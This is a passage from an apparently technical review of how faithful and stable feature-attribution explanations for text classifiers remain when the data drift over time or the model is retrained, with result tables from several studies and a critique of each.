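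Gradient-times-input was just as steady on those five datasets, with averages that went from 1.20 to 1.25 and from 1.65 to 1.64. The attention-weighted gradient's advantage is therefore its higher scores, not its steadiness. A method can also be steady because it never worked, as with GradientSHAP on AG News, where its ratios stayed between 0.97 and 1.03 in all three periods.

The results on FactCheck contradict the further claim that the attention-weighted gradient beats random tokens by a large margin in every setting. The method's comprehensiveness ratio on that dataset fell from 2.85 to 0.99 and 1.06 in the two later periods, about the level of chance. In the first of those periods, it ranked sixth of the eight methods on comprehensiveness.

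F1 did not reflect this. On FactCheck it stayed between 70.6 and 73.5, and it was highest in the latest period, when the method did barely better than chance. On music reviews, F1 fell by 11.1 points, but the comprehensiveness ratio of the attention-weighted gradient fell only from 2.71 to 2.52. A developer who checked explanations only after accuracy fell would have checked the music classifier but not the FactCheck classifier.

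The age of the text is also a poor guide to faithfulness. The latest Yelp reviews are typically ten years newer than the training reviews, by far the largest gap in the study, but F1 hardly changed. The sufficiency ratio of the attention-weighted gradient rose, while its comprehensiveness ratio fell by a tenth. The most frequent words in the method's Yelp rationales, such as "delicious" and "amazing", stayed mostly the same, although "experience" became common in the latest period.

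Small differences between periods mean little, so the change from 2.18 to 2.06 on pantry reviews is not good evidence of a decline. Zhao and colleagues published no standard deviations for the ratios, but their results for music reviews give an idea of the variation. When the classifier was trained and tested on random samples from all years, the attention-weighted gradient had a sufficiency ratio of 3.19 and a comprehensiveness ratio of 1.61, compared with 1.31 and 2.71 when the classifier was trained on older reviews and tested on the same period. Neither test used text newer than the training data, so a different training sample changed these ratios far more than the later reviews did.

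### The drop on FactCheck

The drop on FactCheck is too large to dismiss in this way, and it appears in both later test sets, each with 1,368 stories. From the training period to the first later period, the sufficiency ratio fell for all eight methods and the comprehensiveness ratio fell for seven. In the latest period, all eight comprehensiveness ratios were between 0.83 and 1.18.

If eight different methods lose their advantage at the same time, the cause is probably something they share. They all explain the same classifier, and every ratio has the random score as its denominator.

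Suppose that random tokens had a comprehensiveness of 0.30 in the training period. The attention-weighted gradient's ratio of 2.85 then corresponds to a score of about 0.86. Two different changes could produce the later ratio of 1.06:

- The random score stays at 0.30 and the method's score falls to 0.32. The method no longer finds the tokens that matter.
- The random score rises to 0.80 and the method's score stays at about 0.85. The method still finds tokens that matter, but removing almost any others has nearly the same effect.

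The published ratios are compatible with both changes. Normalized scores cannot exceed 1, so raw attention's ratio of 1.18 in the latest period implies a random score of at most 0.85, and the example's value of 0.80 fits. Under the second change, the heat map would still be of little use, because most words in the story would matter about as much as the few it highlights. But the cause would be a fragile classifier, so a different attribution method would not help.

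A change in label shares could also have contributed. If most later stories belong to the class the classifier predicts for an empty input, the null difference is small and the normalized scores are unreliable. Zhao and colleagues do not report label shares, so this is a guess. Publishing the raw scores of random tokens and the label shares for each period would show which explanation is right.

### Classifiers trained on rationales

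Zhao and colleagues also used FRESH, in which a second classifier learns from the extracted tokens alone. They kept the top 20% of tokens in each text and compared the second classifier's F1 with that of BERT on the full text. Each cell again gives the same-period result and the two later ones.

| Dataset | BERT, full text | FRESH, attention-weighted gradient | FRESH, DeepLIFT | FRESH, gradient-times-input |
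|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.1, 87.5, 85.5 | 87.0, 84.6, 83.3 | 86.7, 83.6, 81.6 | 81.5, 75.0, 73.7 |
| X-FACT | 38.2, 37.4, 38.2 | 32.5, 32.6, 30.0 | 28.3, 21.4, 21.6 | 27.2, 18.3, 24.4 |
| FactCheck | 71.1, 70.6, 73.5 | 71.8, 72.1, 74.2 | 64.7, 67.0, 65.7 | 53.2, 45.9, 42.8 |
| Amazon music | 69.3, 63.7, 58.2 | 63.6, 52.5, 50.2 | 70.9, 61.7, 56.3 | 51.2, 49.3, 44.6 |
| Amazon pantry | 69.6, 68.2, 68.1 | 62.2, 58.9, 57.8 | 54.2, 52.3, 51.0 | 49.2, 47.5, 47.4 |
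| Yelp | 60.3, 59.2, 61.0 | 56.5, 55.0, 58.5 | 52.2, 52.4, 54.0 | 43.4, 46.1, 45.5 |

They conclude that FRESH with the attention-weighted gradient degrades no more over time than BERT does. This is true for AG News, FactCheck and Yelp, but the gap to BERT grew from 5.7 points to 11.2 and 8.0 on music reviews, and from 7.4 to 9.3 and 10.3 on pantry reviews.

On FactCheck, FRESH with the attention-weighted gradient did slightly better than full-text BERT in every period, even though that method's rationales did no better than random tokens in the comprehensiveness test on the later stories. On music reviews, by contrast, gradient-times-input kept a comprehensiveness ratio above 1.7, but FRESH with this method scored 18.1 F1 points below the full-text model even in the training period.

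Sufficiency scores and FRESH results conflict most for DeepLIFT. Its sufficiency ratio was lower than that of gradient-times-input on all 18 test sets, but FRESH did better with DeepLIFT's rationales on 17 of them. On same-period music reviews, DeepLIFT had half the sufficiency of random tokens (a ratio of 0.51), but FRESH with its rationales reached an F1 of 70.9, above the 69.3 for full text. Li and colleagues similarly found that, with their REGEX training, DeepLIFT and the attention-weighted gradient gave the best FRESH classifiers. On Yelp, the DeepLIFT version reached 97.1, compared with 96.9 for the full text.

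To investigate the conflict, Zhao and colleagues ran an agreement test. They treated the second classifier as a layperson who sees only the rationale and must guess the original model's prediction. They scored its answers by F1 against the original model's predictions instead of the correct labels. If sufficiency were reliable, the attention-weighted gradient should have scored highest, gradient-times-input second and DeepLIFT last.

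The attention-weighted gradient ranked first on most datasets. On FactCheck, its agreement with the original model was close to 100% in all three periods. But DeepLIFT consistently beat gradient-times-input and sometimes beat the attention-weighted gradient. On the later Yelp reviews, agreement was about 80% for DeepLIFT and 55% for gradient-times-input.

The study also included HardKuma and SPECTRA, a similar model whose selection involves no randomness. Zhao and colleagues recommend using either on newer text only if it performs as well as a full-text model on the training period. HardKuma met this condition on music reviews, where its F1 scores were 65.8, 56.9 and 52.1, compared with 66.4, 59.1 and 54.4 for a full-text LSTM.

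HardKuma clearly failed on other datasets. On X-FACT, all five runs had the same F1 within each period, ranging from 9.9 to 12.7 across periods, which suggests that they always predicted the same class. On FactCheck, it kept about 79% of each text, so its rationales explained very little. In some of these cases its F1 barely changed over time, but only because it was already so low.

### Why the tests disagree

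Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency cannot be trusted on newer text and is doubtful on familiar text. Their results cast equal doubt on comprehensiveness, on which DeepLIFT also scored below gradient-times-input in all 18 test sets. The disagreement is therefore between removal tests and tests that train a new classifier.

As in the transfers between domains, one likely reason is that only FRESH's second classifier was trained on fragments, so it can use evidence that the original classifier would have missed in that form.

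Zhao and Aletras provide some evidence on this in their later work on soft masking. The table shows, for each method, how often each test scored a real attribution above a random one.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, hard | Comprehensiveness, soft | Sufficiency, hard | Sufficiency, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.404 | 0.525 | 0.400 | 0.479 |
| Attention-weighted gradient | 0.405 | 0.514 | 0.383 | 0.480 |
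| Gradient-times-input | 0.358 | 0.526 | 0.300 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.428 | 0.516 | 0.368 | 0.467 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.372 | 0.561 | 0.294 | 0.441 |

DeepLIFT ranked second to last on comprehensiveness when the test removed whole tokens, and first when it used soft masking. This fits the idea that removing whole tokens had put DeepLIFT at a disadvantage. But it ranked last on sufficiency with both kinds of masking, so damage to the input cannot be the only reason for that result.

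Repeated words may also lower faithfulness scores. Zhao and Aletras describe an abstract about the blood pressure drug aliskiren, in which DeepLIFT's top 20% of tokens included "aliskiren", "from" and "in" several times. A random selection was more varied and had slightly higher comprehensiveness (0.853 compared with 0.813). They suggest that words such as "from" score highly because BERT mixes information between neighbouring positions. Repeats take up places in the rationale without adding evidence, which lowers its score in a removal test. A classifier trained on such rationales can learn to rely on the drug's name and ignore the rest.

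The agreement test has its own weakness, because a rationale can pass it while hiding how close the original decision was. An attribution method selects evidence for the class that the model predicted. Suppose a review contains both "terrific" and "dull", and the original model predicts "negative" with a probability of only 0.55. Ranking the words by their signed scores for "negative" puts "dull" in the rationale and leaves "terrific" out. The second classifier then receives one-sided evidence and also predicts "negative". If the original model had leaned slightly toward "positive", the rationale would have contained "terrific", and the second classifier would again have agreed with the original model.

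Some of the FactCheck results support this explanation. With the attention-weighted gradient, the standard deviation of FRESH's F1 over five runs was at most 0.2 in every period, compared with 1.7 to 2.7 for full-text BERT. FRESH's classifiers would probably have differed more if they had learned the task independently. They seem to have reproduced the predictions of a single original model, including its mistakes. Near-perfect agreement then shows that the prediction can be inferred from the rationale, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

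Zhao and colleagues trained the second classifier for five rounds and the full-text classifier for three, which further complicates the comparison. This difference might help explain why, on the random split of FactCheck, FRESH with DeepLIFT reached 83.9 and full-text BERT only 74.4, even though BERT had access to five times as much of each story.

Neither result on FactCheck is enough on its own to show whether heat maps stay faithful on newer text, because the chance-level ratios could come from a fragile classifier and the near-perfect agreement from one-sided selection. Anyone who has to use heat maps on such data has no good evidence that they are still faithful, and the second classifier's high F1 does not provide it.

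### How accuracy changes over time

Researchers have studied how accuracy declines over time much more than how faithfulness does, partly because accuracy is easier to measure. A common mistake is to test on a random sample from all years. Zhao and colleagues found that a classifier tested this way scored an F1 of 71.4 on music reviews, whereas one trained on older reviews scored 58.2 on the newest ones. Part of this gap arises because the first classifier had a third more training data.

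In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate 411-million-parameter language model on web text from each year and tested it on text from every other year. Its prediction error, relative to that of the model trained on the test year, grew smoothly with the distance between the two years. It grew faster when the test year came after the training year than when it came before.

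On a specific task, however, performance can rise or fall on newer text, so the steady F1 on Yelp is not especially surprising. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-5.6, a 2026 model from OpenAI, did worse on newer items in a test of predicting scientific citations and better on newer items in a test of questions about the news. They also tested 19 open models on 12 dated benchmarks and found that a model's score on the most recent year predicted its next score better than older results did.

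More capable models are not necessarily more stable. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that newer language models often lose performance faster than older ones on tasks about the period after their release.

For classifiers, the type of network matters. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained models on all data up to a cutoff date, tested them on earlier and later periods, and repeated this for many cutoffs. One task was to predict the star rating of Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023. They measured squared error, weighted so that rare ratings counted as much as common ones.

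Recurrent networks fitted the training period best, with an error as low as 0.680, but they also got worse fastest. Their error rose by up to 0.128 on later reviews, and by 0.242 on average for those trained only on the earliest reviews. A simple network that ignores word order started at about 0.76 and rose by 0.075 to 0.089. Frozen encoders, which are pretrained networks where only a small added output layer is trained, started between 0.806 and 1.022 but generally rose less. DeBERTa-v3, a relative of BERT, was the most stable, with a rise of 0.043.

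Holzinger and Colletti explain this by the features that each network uses. A network that follows the exact wording of reviews learns patterns specific to the training years, and these are the first to go out of date. Their second text task, sorting scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subject areas, fits this explanation less well. All the trained families had nearly the same accuracy and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points on later papers. DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5 points and another frozen encoder, ELECTRA, lost 7.3. DeBERTa-v3 was the most stable model on reviews but among the least stable on scientific papers, so its result on reviews is not a reason to choose it for a different task.

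These results provide little evidence about the classifiers that Zhao and colleagues used. Holzinger and Colletti never retrained a whole encoder such as BERT on a task. Their recurrent, convolutional and transformer models all took their input from the same frozen RoBERTa network. The models also differed in size, and the comparison includes no significance tests.

In a third task, networks classified yearbook portraits by sex, and the gradient heat maps for a convolutional network were concentrated on the eyes. Holzinger and Colletti take this as a sign that the network depends on small details that change with fashion. Their argument depends on the heat maps being faithful on portraits from later decades, which they did not test.

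### Limits of the evidence on text

BERT was pretrained on text available by 2018, so much of the "newer" text in the 2022 study was not new to it. The later AG News articles are from 2007 and 2008, so pretraining probably covered their events and vocabulary before Zhao and colleagues trained BERT on the older articles. The later Amazon and X-FACT texts end in 2018. For these datasets, the study tests the effect of using old task-specific training data with a language model pretrained on more recent text.

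Only FactCheck and Yelp have later test sets written entirely after BERT's release. One showed the largest drop in the study and the other almost none. Two datasets are too few to say which result is typical, and they also differ from the rest in ways other than BERT's missing knowledge.

Some of the later periods are also very short. The second AG News test set covers 50 days, so a few big stories could dominate it. The second Yelp set appears to cover more than a year, with about half of its reviews coming from less than three weeks: its median date is 1 January 2022 and its last review is from 19 January. Results from such sets may reflect a season or an event more than a lasting change in language.

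Splitting data by date can mix several types of shift with changes in how the data was collected. Thomas and colleagues report that in 2017 the number of distinct websites doubled in one large collection of web text and tripled in another, as Common Crawl, the archive behind both, extended its coverage. A researcher who looked only at dates might have mistaken this for a change in how people write. Similarly, if a fact-checking collection added new sources around 2019, this could produce a drop like the one on FactCheck even if the language of misinformation had not changed.

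Zhao and colleagues note that their data are all in English and that some methods may behave differently in other languages. Their newest text is from January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector for machine-written text on two collections of web pages, and its estimates were flat until that release and rose sharply afterwards. A review classifier in use today may receive many reviews that a language model wrote or edited, and the 2022 experiments could not include this kind of shift.

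As of December 2026, no replication of these experiments on text appears to have been published. The closest later study of faithfulness over time is Ozechi's, which used payment records and a fraud detector. *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts* proposes an index that shows when explanations change over time, but it tests the index only on simulated time series and measures consistency, not faithfulness. The code for the 2022 study is public, so repeating it with newer reviews, several later periods of equal length and the raw scores of random tokens would need little new software.

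## Explanations after the model is retrained on newer data

Zhao and colleagues kept each BERT classifier fixed, but an organisation whose classifier has lost accuracy usually retrains it on newer data. The explanation for the same review may then change, even if the prediction stays the same.

Some of the change in a model's explanations after retraining would happen even without new data. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a RoBERTa-type model on each of several tasks. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the output layer. They explained the predictions with LRP and correlated each model's token scores with the average scores of the others. When the label depended only on whether a sentence contained "John" or "James",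 the correlation was almost perfect. The correlation differed significantly between two real tasks, sorting scientific abstracts by field and separating news from opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary is the reason. To find out how much newer data changed its model's explanations, an organisation should therefore also retrain on the old data with a new seed and compare.

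### Why some models change less than others

Meyer and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much a model's gradients can change when developers fine-tune it on shifted data, starting from its old parameters. They first bounded the change in the parameters, then the resulting change in the gradients.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters before and after fine-tuning. The distance d between the two datasets is the average distance between paired examples, with the pairs chosen to make it as small as possible. Weight decay adds γ‖θ‖² to the training loss, which penalises large parameters. The first limit is

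‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L·d/γ) + C,

where L measures how strongly the old model responds to changes in its input and C is a small constant. If the inputs have moved only a short way, the old parameters' loss on the new data is at most about L·d above the best achievable. Weight decay gives the loss the shape of a bowl that rises by at least γr² at a distance r from its lowest point. The old parameters can therefore be no further from the new optimum than the distance at which γr² reaches L·d. If L·d is 0.01, this distance is 3.2 for γ = 0.001 and 1.0 for γ = 0.01.

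How much the gradients change for a given change in parameters depends on the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. A ReLU has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Softplus is similar but has a rounded corner, whose sharpness is set by β. If retraining moves a unit's input from −0.02 to 0.02, the slope of a ReLU changes from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with β = 5 changes only from 0.475 to 0.525.

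The proof assumes that the loss is quadratic near its minimum and that training always finds the same minimum. Large networks have many minima that are about equally good, so the second assumption fails for a model like BERT. The part about curvature covers only networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs. The distance d compares inputs but not labels, so the limit does not cover concept drift. For example, if a company relabels three-star reviews from positive to negative, d is zero even though the model will change. Meyer and colleagues use the limit only to predict which choices should make gradients more stable, and they point out that gradients can also be stable for other reasons.

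### How much the top features changed

They tested the predictions on small networks with three tabular datasets. One has 2,928 records of health and economic data by country, used to predict whether life expectancy is above the global median. The others cover loan applications (23 features) and personal income (6 features). For loans and income, they simulated a shift by adding random noise to the training data. Only the life-expectancy experiment involved a change over time. The old model was trained on records from before 2012, and the new one on the full dataset, including the earlier records.

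In this experiment, the new model was trained from scratch with the same random initial weights as the old one. The first number in each cell is the average share of the five highest-ranked features that stayed in the top five with the same sign. The second is the share of records for which all five stayed in the top five with the same sign.

| Method | Life expectancy | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
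| Gradient | 0.61, 0.03 | 0.55, 0.01 | 0.85, 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.59, 0.06 | 0.66, 0.07 | 0.97, 0.84 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.61, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.09 | 0.84, 0.32 |

The old life-expectancy model was 93.9% accurate on test data and the new one 93.7%, yet the gradient's top five features or their signs changed for 97% of records. Comparing accuracy would therefore not have revealed the change. The figures for income are high partly because there are only six features, so any two sets of five share at least four.

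Weight decay and softplus both helped, as predicted. On the life-expectancy data, the average change in the gradient fell from 0.295 without weight decay to 0.150 with γ = 0.001 and 0.003 with γ = 0.01. This hundredfold drop exaggerates the benefit, because strong weight decay probably shrinks the gradients, and small gradients can't differ by much. The share of top features that stayed the same does not depend on gradient size, and it rose only from 0.63 to 0.73. Softplus with β = 5 raised it to 0.77. After retraining, accuracy was about one point lower with either change.

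Meyer and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning the old model over training a new one from scratch. With the same weight decay, fine-tuning changed the parameters by 1.53 and retraining by 3.50, although the gradients changed by similar amounts (0.122 and 0.150). The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the models in the fine-tuning experiment had trained for thousands of rounds and those in the retraining experiment for 80. In a separate experiment on the loan data, more training rounds, higher learning rates and smaller batches all made explanations less stable.

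It is unclear how much of this advice applies to text classifiers, because BERT already uses a smooth activation function and much of its curvature comes from attention and LayerNorm.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad was by far the most stable method in these experiments. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, developed it for image classifiers, whose gradient heat maps often look speckled. They found that a pixel's gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person, and suggested that such fluctuations are mostly meaningless. SmoothGrad averages them out by adding random noise to the input n times and computing a gradient each time:

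score(x) = (1/n) Σₖ g(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

For text, the noise is added to the embeddings. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10 to 20% of the input's range worked well on photographs, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little further difference. They judged this by looking at the heat maps, so their results don't show which settings give faithful attributions.

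Adding the tiny oscillation 0.001·sin(10,000x) to a model can change its slope by as much as 10. Averaging the slope over noisy copies of the input reduces this effect. With σ = 0.001, the noise spreads the copies over more than a full cycle of the wave, so the wave's positive and negative slopes nearly cancel. With 50 copies, the remaining error is typically about 1.

The SmoothGrad score, averaged over all possible noise, is exactly the gradient of a blurred model whose output at each point is the original model's average output nearby. Blurring rounds off the corners of ReLUs, much as softplus does, which helps explain why SmoothGrad is so stable. But the original model made the prediction, and a larger σ blurs away more detail, including detail that the original model may have used.

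### Stable explanations that are wrong

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reliability index of 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation after a small change such as retraining. A method that always highlighted adjectives would score 1, the highest possible value, whatever the model relied on. Sengupta and colleagues therefore present the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness.

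Stability and faithfulness also differ in real text classifiers. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained BERT and three related models on four datasets. They trained each classifier again on the same data, with different starting weights in the output layers. They also made an "untrained" version by replacing the first classifier's output layers with random ones.

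The table gives averages over all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Overlap is the number of tokens in the top quarter of both explanations, as a percentage of the tokens in the top quarter of either. Two random rankings would overlap by about 14%. The last column gives the percentage of tokens removed, highest-scoring first, before the prediction changed (lower is better).

| Scores | Overlap with second classifier | Overlap with untrained version | Tokens removed |
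|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 | 48 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 | 47 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 | 44 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 | 27 |
| Random | – | – | 62 |

The gradient norm's top tokens were as similar to those of a model with random output layers as to those of a properly trained model. Much of the gradient norm's stability therefore seems to come from the encoder, regardless of what the classifier does with the encoder's output. Some overlap was expected because the model with random output layers kept the first classifier's encoder, but a high overlap was not inevitable, since KernelSHAP's was only 29%.

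The gradient norm was the most stable method but not the most faithful. KernelSHAP was slightly less stable but needed far fewer token removals, although the removal test favours it because it also computes its scores by hiding tokens. Integrated gradients were the least stable but still did slightly better on this test than the gradient norm.

SmoothGrad was no more stable than the other methods here, despite its large lead on tabular data. The two experiments differ in several ways, including that Zafar and colleagues ignored the signs of attributions and changed the starting weights instead of the data. Still, it isn't safe to assume without testing that SmoothGrad will keep a text classifier's explanations stable.

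Tests on images also give conflicting evidence about SmoothGrad's faithfulness. In the remove-and-retrain experiments of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, averaging 15 noisy gradients did worse than using a single one, but squaring the gradients before averaging them did far better than either. The error that Cai and colleagues found in this test may partly explain this, since it affects signed scores and squaring removes the sign. In their last-layer version of the test, adding noise to integrated gradients helped.

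A stable explanation can also be uninformative because there is nothing to highlight. In another experiment by Loncour and colleagues, one class was marked by the name "John" and the other contained only sentences without it. No word in the sentences without "John" was evidence for their class, but the models' scores still had a correlation of about 0.7. The highest scores tended to fall at the beginning and end of the sentence and around where the name would have been.

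Some developers train models to keep their explanations stable. When they teach an image classifier new classes in stages, they store its heat maps for some old images and penalise later changes to those maps. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, object that the penalty preserves a mistake if the model already relied on the background when the maps were stored. They instead take the target regions from a separate system that locates named features such as "curved beak". The same objection applies to a review classifier that relies on "4/10", because forcing its explanations to stay the same may stop it from learning to rely on anything better.

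A stability score also depends on the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared heat maps for chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning, using only images that all the networks classified correctly both times. With one gradient-based method, the highlighted areas overlapped by 0.78 for the network InceptionV3 and 0.70 for DenseNet201. With another, the overlap was lower for InceptionV3 (0.64) than for DenseNet201 (0.69). Anyone claiming that a model's explanations are stable should therefore name the method.

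### A fraud detector in four later periods

Ozechi measured faithfulness directly, for both a fixed model and retrained ones, using card transactions with 376 features. The earliest 60% of transactions formed the training period, and the rest formed four later periods of 59,054 each.

Between 54% and 70% of the features had a significantly different distribution in each later period. To look for concept drift, Ozechi trained a fraud classifier on the first period and found no significant loss of performance later. In a second test, a classifier trained to distinguish old transactions from new ones performed no better when it was also given the fraud labels. Neither result rules out concept drift too small to detect. The share of transactions that were fraudulent also varied, between 3.1% and 4.3%.

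The model under study was an isolation forest, which looks for unusual records without using labels. It repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features, and a record isolated after only a few splits gets a high anomaly score. The explanation method, ExIFFI, credits the features used in the splits that isolated the record, with more credit for splits that left the record in a much smaller group.

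Ozechi tested explanations by replacing the five highest-ranked features with their medians from the training period and measuring the relative change in the anomaly score. The table shows the average change for each detector when its own explanations were used to rank the features.

| Detector trained on | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Change from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
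| Training period (fixed detector) | 0.0349 | 0.0337 | 0.0327 | 0.0317 | −9.1% |
| Period 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0308 | 0.0306 | 0.0293 | −10.7% |
| Period 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0290 | 0.0308 | 0.0304 | −9.2% |
| Period 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0286 | 0.0295 | 0.0303 | −3.5% |
| Period 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0289 | −5.6% |

Ozechi concludes that explanations lose faithfulness as the data drift, but the last row is evidence against this. The detector trained on period 4 had a lower faithfulness value on that period than on period 1, which it had never seen. If distance from the training data caused the decline, the value should have been higher on period 4. The cause is more likely something about the later transactions themselves.

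Importance also became more spread out. The fixed detector's top five features held 18% of the total in period 1 and 17% in period 4. Replacing five features should therefore have a smaller effect, even if the ranking is still correct.

The fixed detector's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the same periods. Ozechi argues that organisations should monitor explanations separately because detection metrics do not reveal a loss of faithfulness. That may be good advice, but in this experiment F1 and faithfulness declined together.

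The second experiment tested old explanations on new models. For each later period, Ozechi retrained the detector on all data through the end of that period. The fixed and retrained detectors then each explained the same transactions, and the retrained detector rescored them after the replacement.

| Features chosen by | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector's explanation | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
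| Fixed detector's explanation | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Random choice | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 |
| Fixed as a share of retrained | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The features identified by the old detector's explanations still mattered to the new detector, with 14 to 16 times the effect of random features. Explanations computed on the new detector were consistently better, so the old ones are useful hints about how it works but not accurate descriptions.

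The gap was already 25% in the first period and hardly grew afterwards, which suggests that most of it comes from simply replacing the model rather than from the drift. Isolation forests are trained with randomness, so a second forest trained on the same old data would also give somewhat different explanations. Ozechi did not include that comparison.

The design of the second experiment also works for text classifiers, but the numbers do not carry over because the data are tabular and the method uses no gradients. A developer can compute token attributions for new reviews with both the old and the new classifier, remove each set of top tokens separately, and compare the effects on the new classifier with the effect of removing random tokens. Adding a classifier retrained on the old data with a new seed would show how much of the gap between the two sets is due to newer reviews.

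### How token scores change during training

Explanations also change within a single training run. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked this in two small relatives of BERT, DistilBERT and MiniLM, over five epochs (complete passes through the training data). One task was to classify film reviews and the other to decide whether a sentence answers a question. After every epoch, Dhayalkar computed absolute gradient-times-input scores for the same 500 texts. The measure of change is

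Dₜ = 1 − average rank correlation between the scores after epoch t and after epoch t − 1.

Dₜ is 0 when the ranking of the tokens stays the same. It fell early in training and then stayed low. Dhayalkar defines the "stabilization point" as the first epoch at which the average of Dₜ and Dₜ₊₁ is no higher than the median of all the D values. Both models reached this point at epoch 3 on both tasks, and accuracy rose by at most one percentage point after that.

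The agreement on epoch 3 follows from the definition. Five epochs give four values, D₂ to D₅. If they fall steadily, their median is the average of D₃ and D₄, the same average that the rule compares with the median at epoch 3. The average of D₂ and D₃ is always higher, so any steadily falling curve gives epoch 3. Dhayalkar also suggests that stopping there could make a model more robust on unfamiliar text, but did not test this.

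In a second, more informative experiment, Dhayalkar added a label-matching token to 80% of the training texts and left the validation texts unchanged. The token's share of total attribution peaked around epoch 3, while validation accuracy stayed fairly high. DistilBERT's best accuracy on the question task was 84.6%, compared with 88.9% without the token. A developer without a clean training run for comparison could easily miss that drop, but someone who knew which token to watch could see the problem in the attribution scores.

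How much the scores change also depends on the type of training. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* tracked attributions across 12 later checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, on instructions that it had failed to follow early in its fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on example answers changed the attributions most, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed them less. The order of the stages may explain part of this difference, because fewer of the early mistakes remained when reinforcement learning began.

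## Attribution for text-generating models

Most evidence on distribution shift so far comes from BERT classifiers, but many organisations now use models that write text, such as Llama and Mistral, even for classification. They put the review in a prompt and ask the model to answer "Positive" or "Negative". The BERT results may not hold for these models, since Arras and colleagues found that the ranking of attribution methods changes between model families.

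Llama and Mistral also differ from BERT in architecture. They are decoder-only models, in which each position receives information only from earlier positions. In "A terrific cast, a dull plot", the position of "terrific" can contain information about "dull" in BERT but not in these models. They predict the next token from the last position.

### One explanation per generated token

A text-generating model writes one token at a time, and each step is a classification with the whole vocabulary as its classes. Any attribution method for classifiers can therefore explain a single step by attributing the logit of the token that the model wrote. This is enough for a one-token answer. If the model answers a 300-token prompt with 200 tokens, there are 200 sets of scores to combine. The first set covers the 300 prompt tokens, and the last also covers the 199 tokens already written.

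The usual method keeps only the scores for prompt tokens and adds them up over the generation steps. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this discards influence that passes through earlier generated tokens. Suppose a prompt has only two relevant tokens, and the model first writes "weak" as its reason and then "negative" as its label.

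| Generated token | Share from "dull" | Share from "4/10" | Share from "weak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| negative | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The direct scores for "negative" rank "4/10" (0.3) above "dull" (0.1). But 60% of the credit went to "weak", and 90% of the credit for "weak" goes to "dull". Passing that credit back gives "dull" 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and "4/10" 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, which reverses the ranking.

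For longer texts, let Aᵢⱼ be the share of token i's credit that goes to the earlier token j. The total influence over all paths is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because a token can depend only on earlier ones. Walker and Ewetz tested this on versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks that need several steps of reasoning. They report average improvements of up to 40% over adding up direct scores, and 134% in the best case.

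The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the method sets negative scores to zero and loses the same information as the method of Chefer and colleagues. Normalising also gives every generated token the same total credit, so in an explanation of a whole sentence, "the" counts as much as "negative". Mistakes also spread between tokens. If the scores for "weak" credit the wrong word, that word also gets 60% of the credit for "negative".

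### Grad-ELLM

The attention-weighted gradient did better than gradient-times-input on BERT, so a version for text-generating models is an obvious thing to try. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose one called Grad-ELLM. For each layer, they compute

scoreᵢ = max(0, λᵢ vᵢ · ∂l/∂o),

where l is the logit of the next token, o is the attention output at the last position, vᵢ is the vector that this position reads from token i, and λᵢ is a weight. They then combine the scores from several layers.

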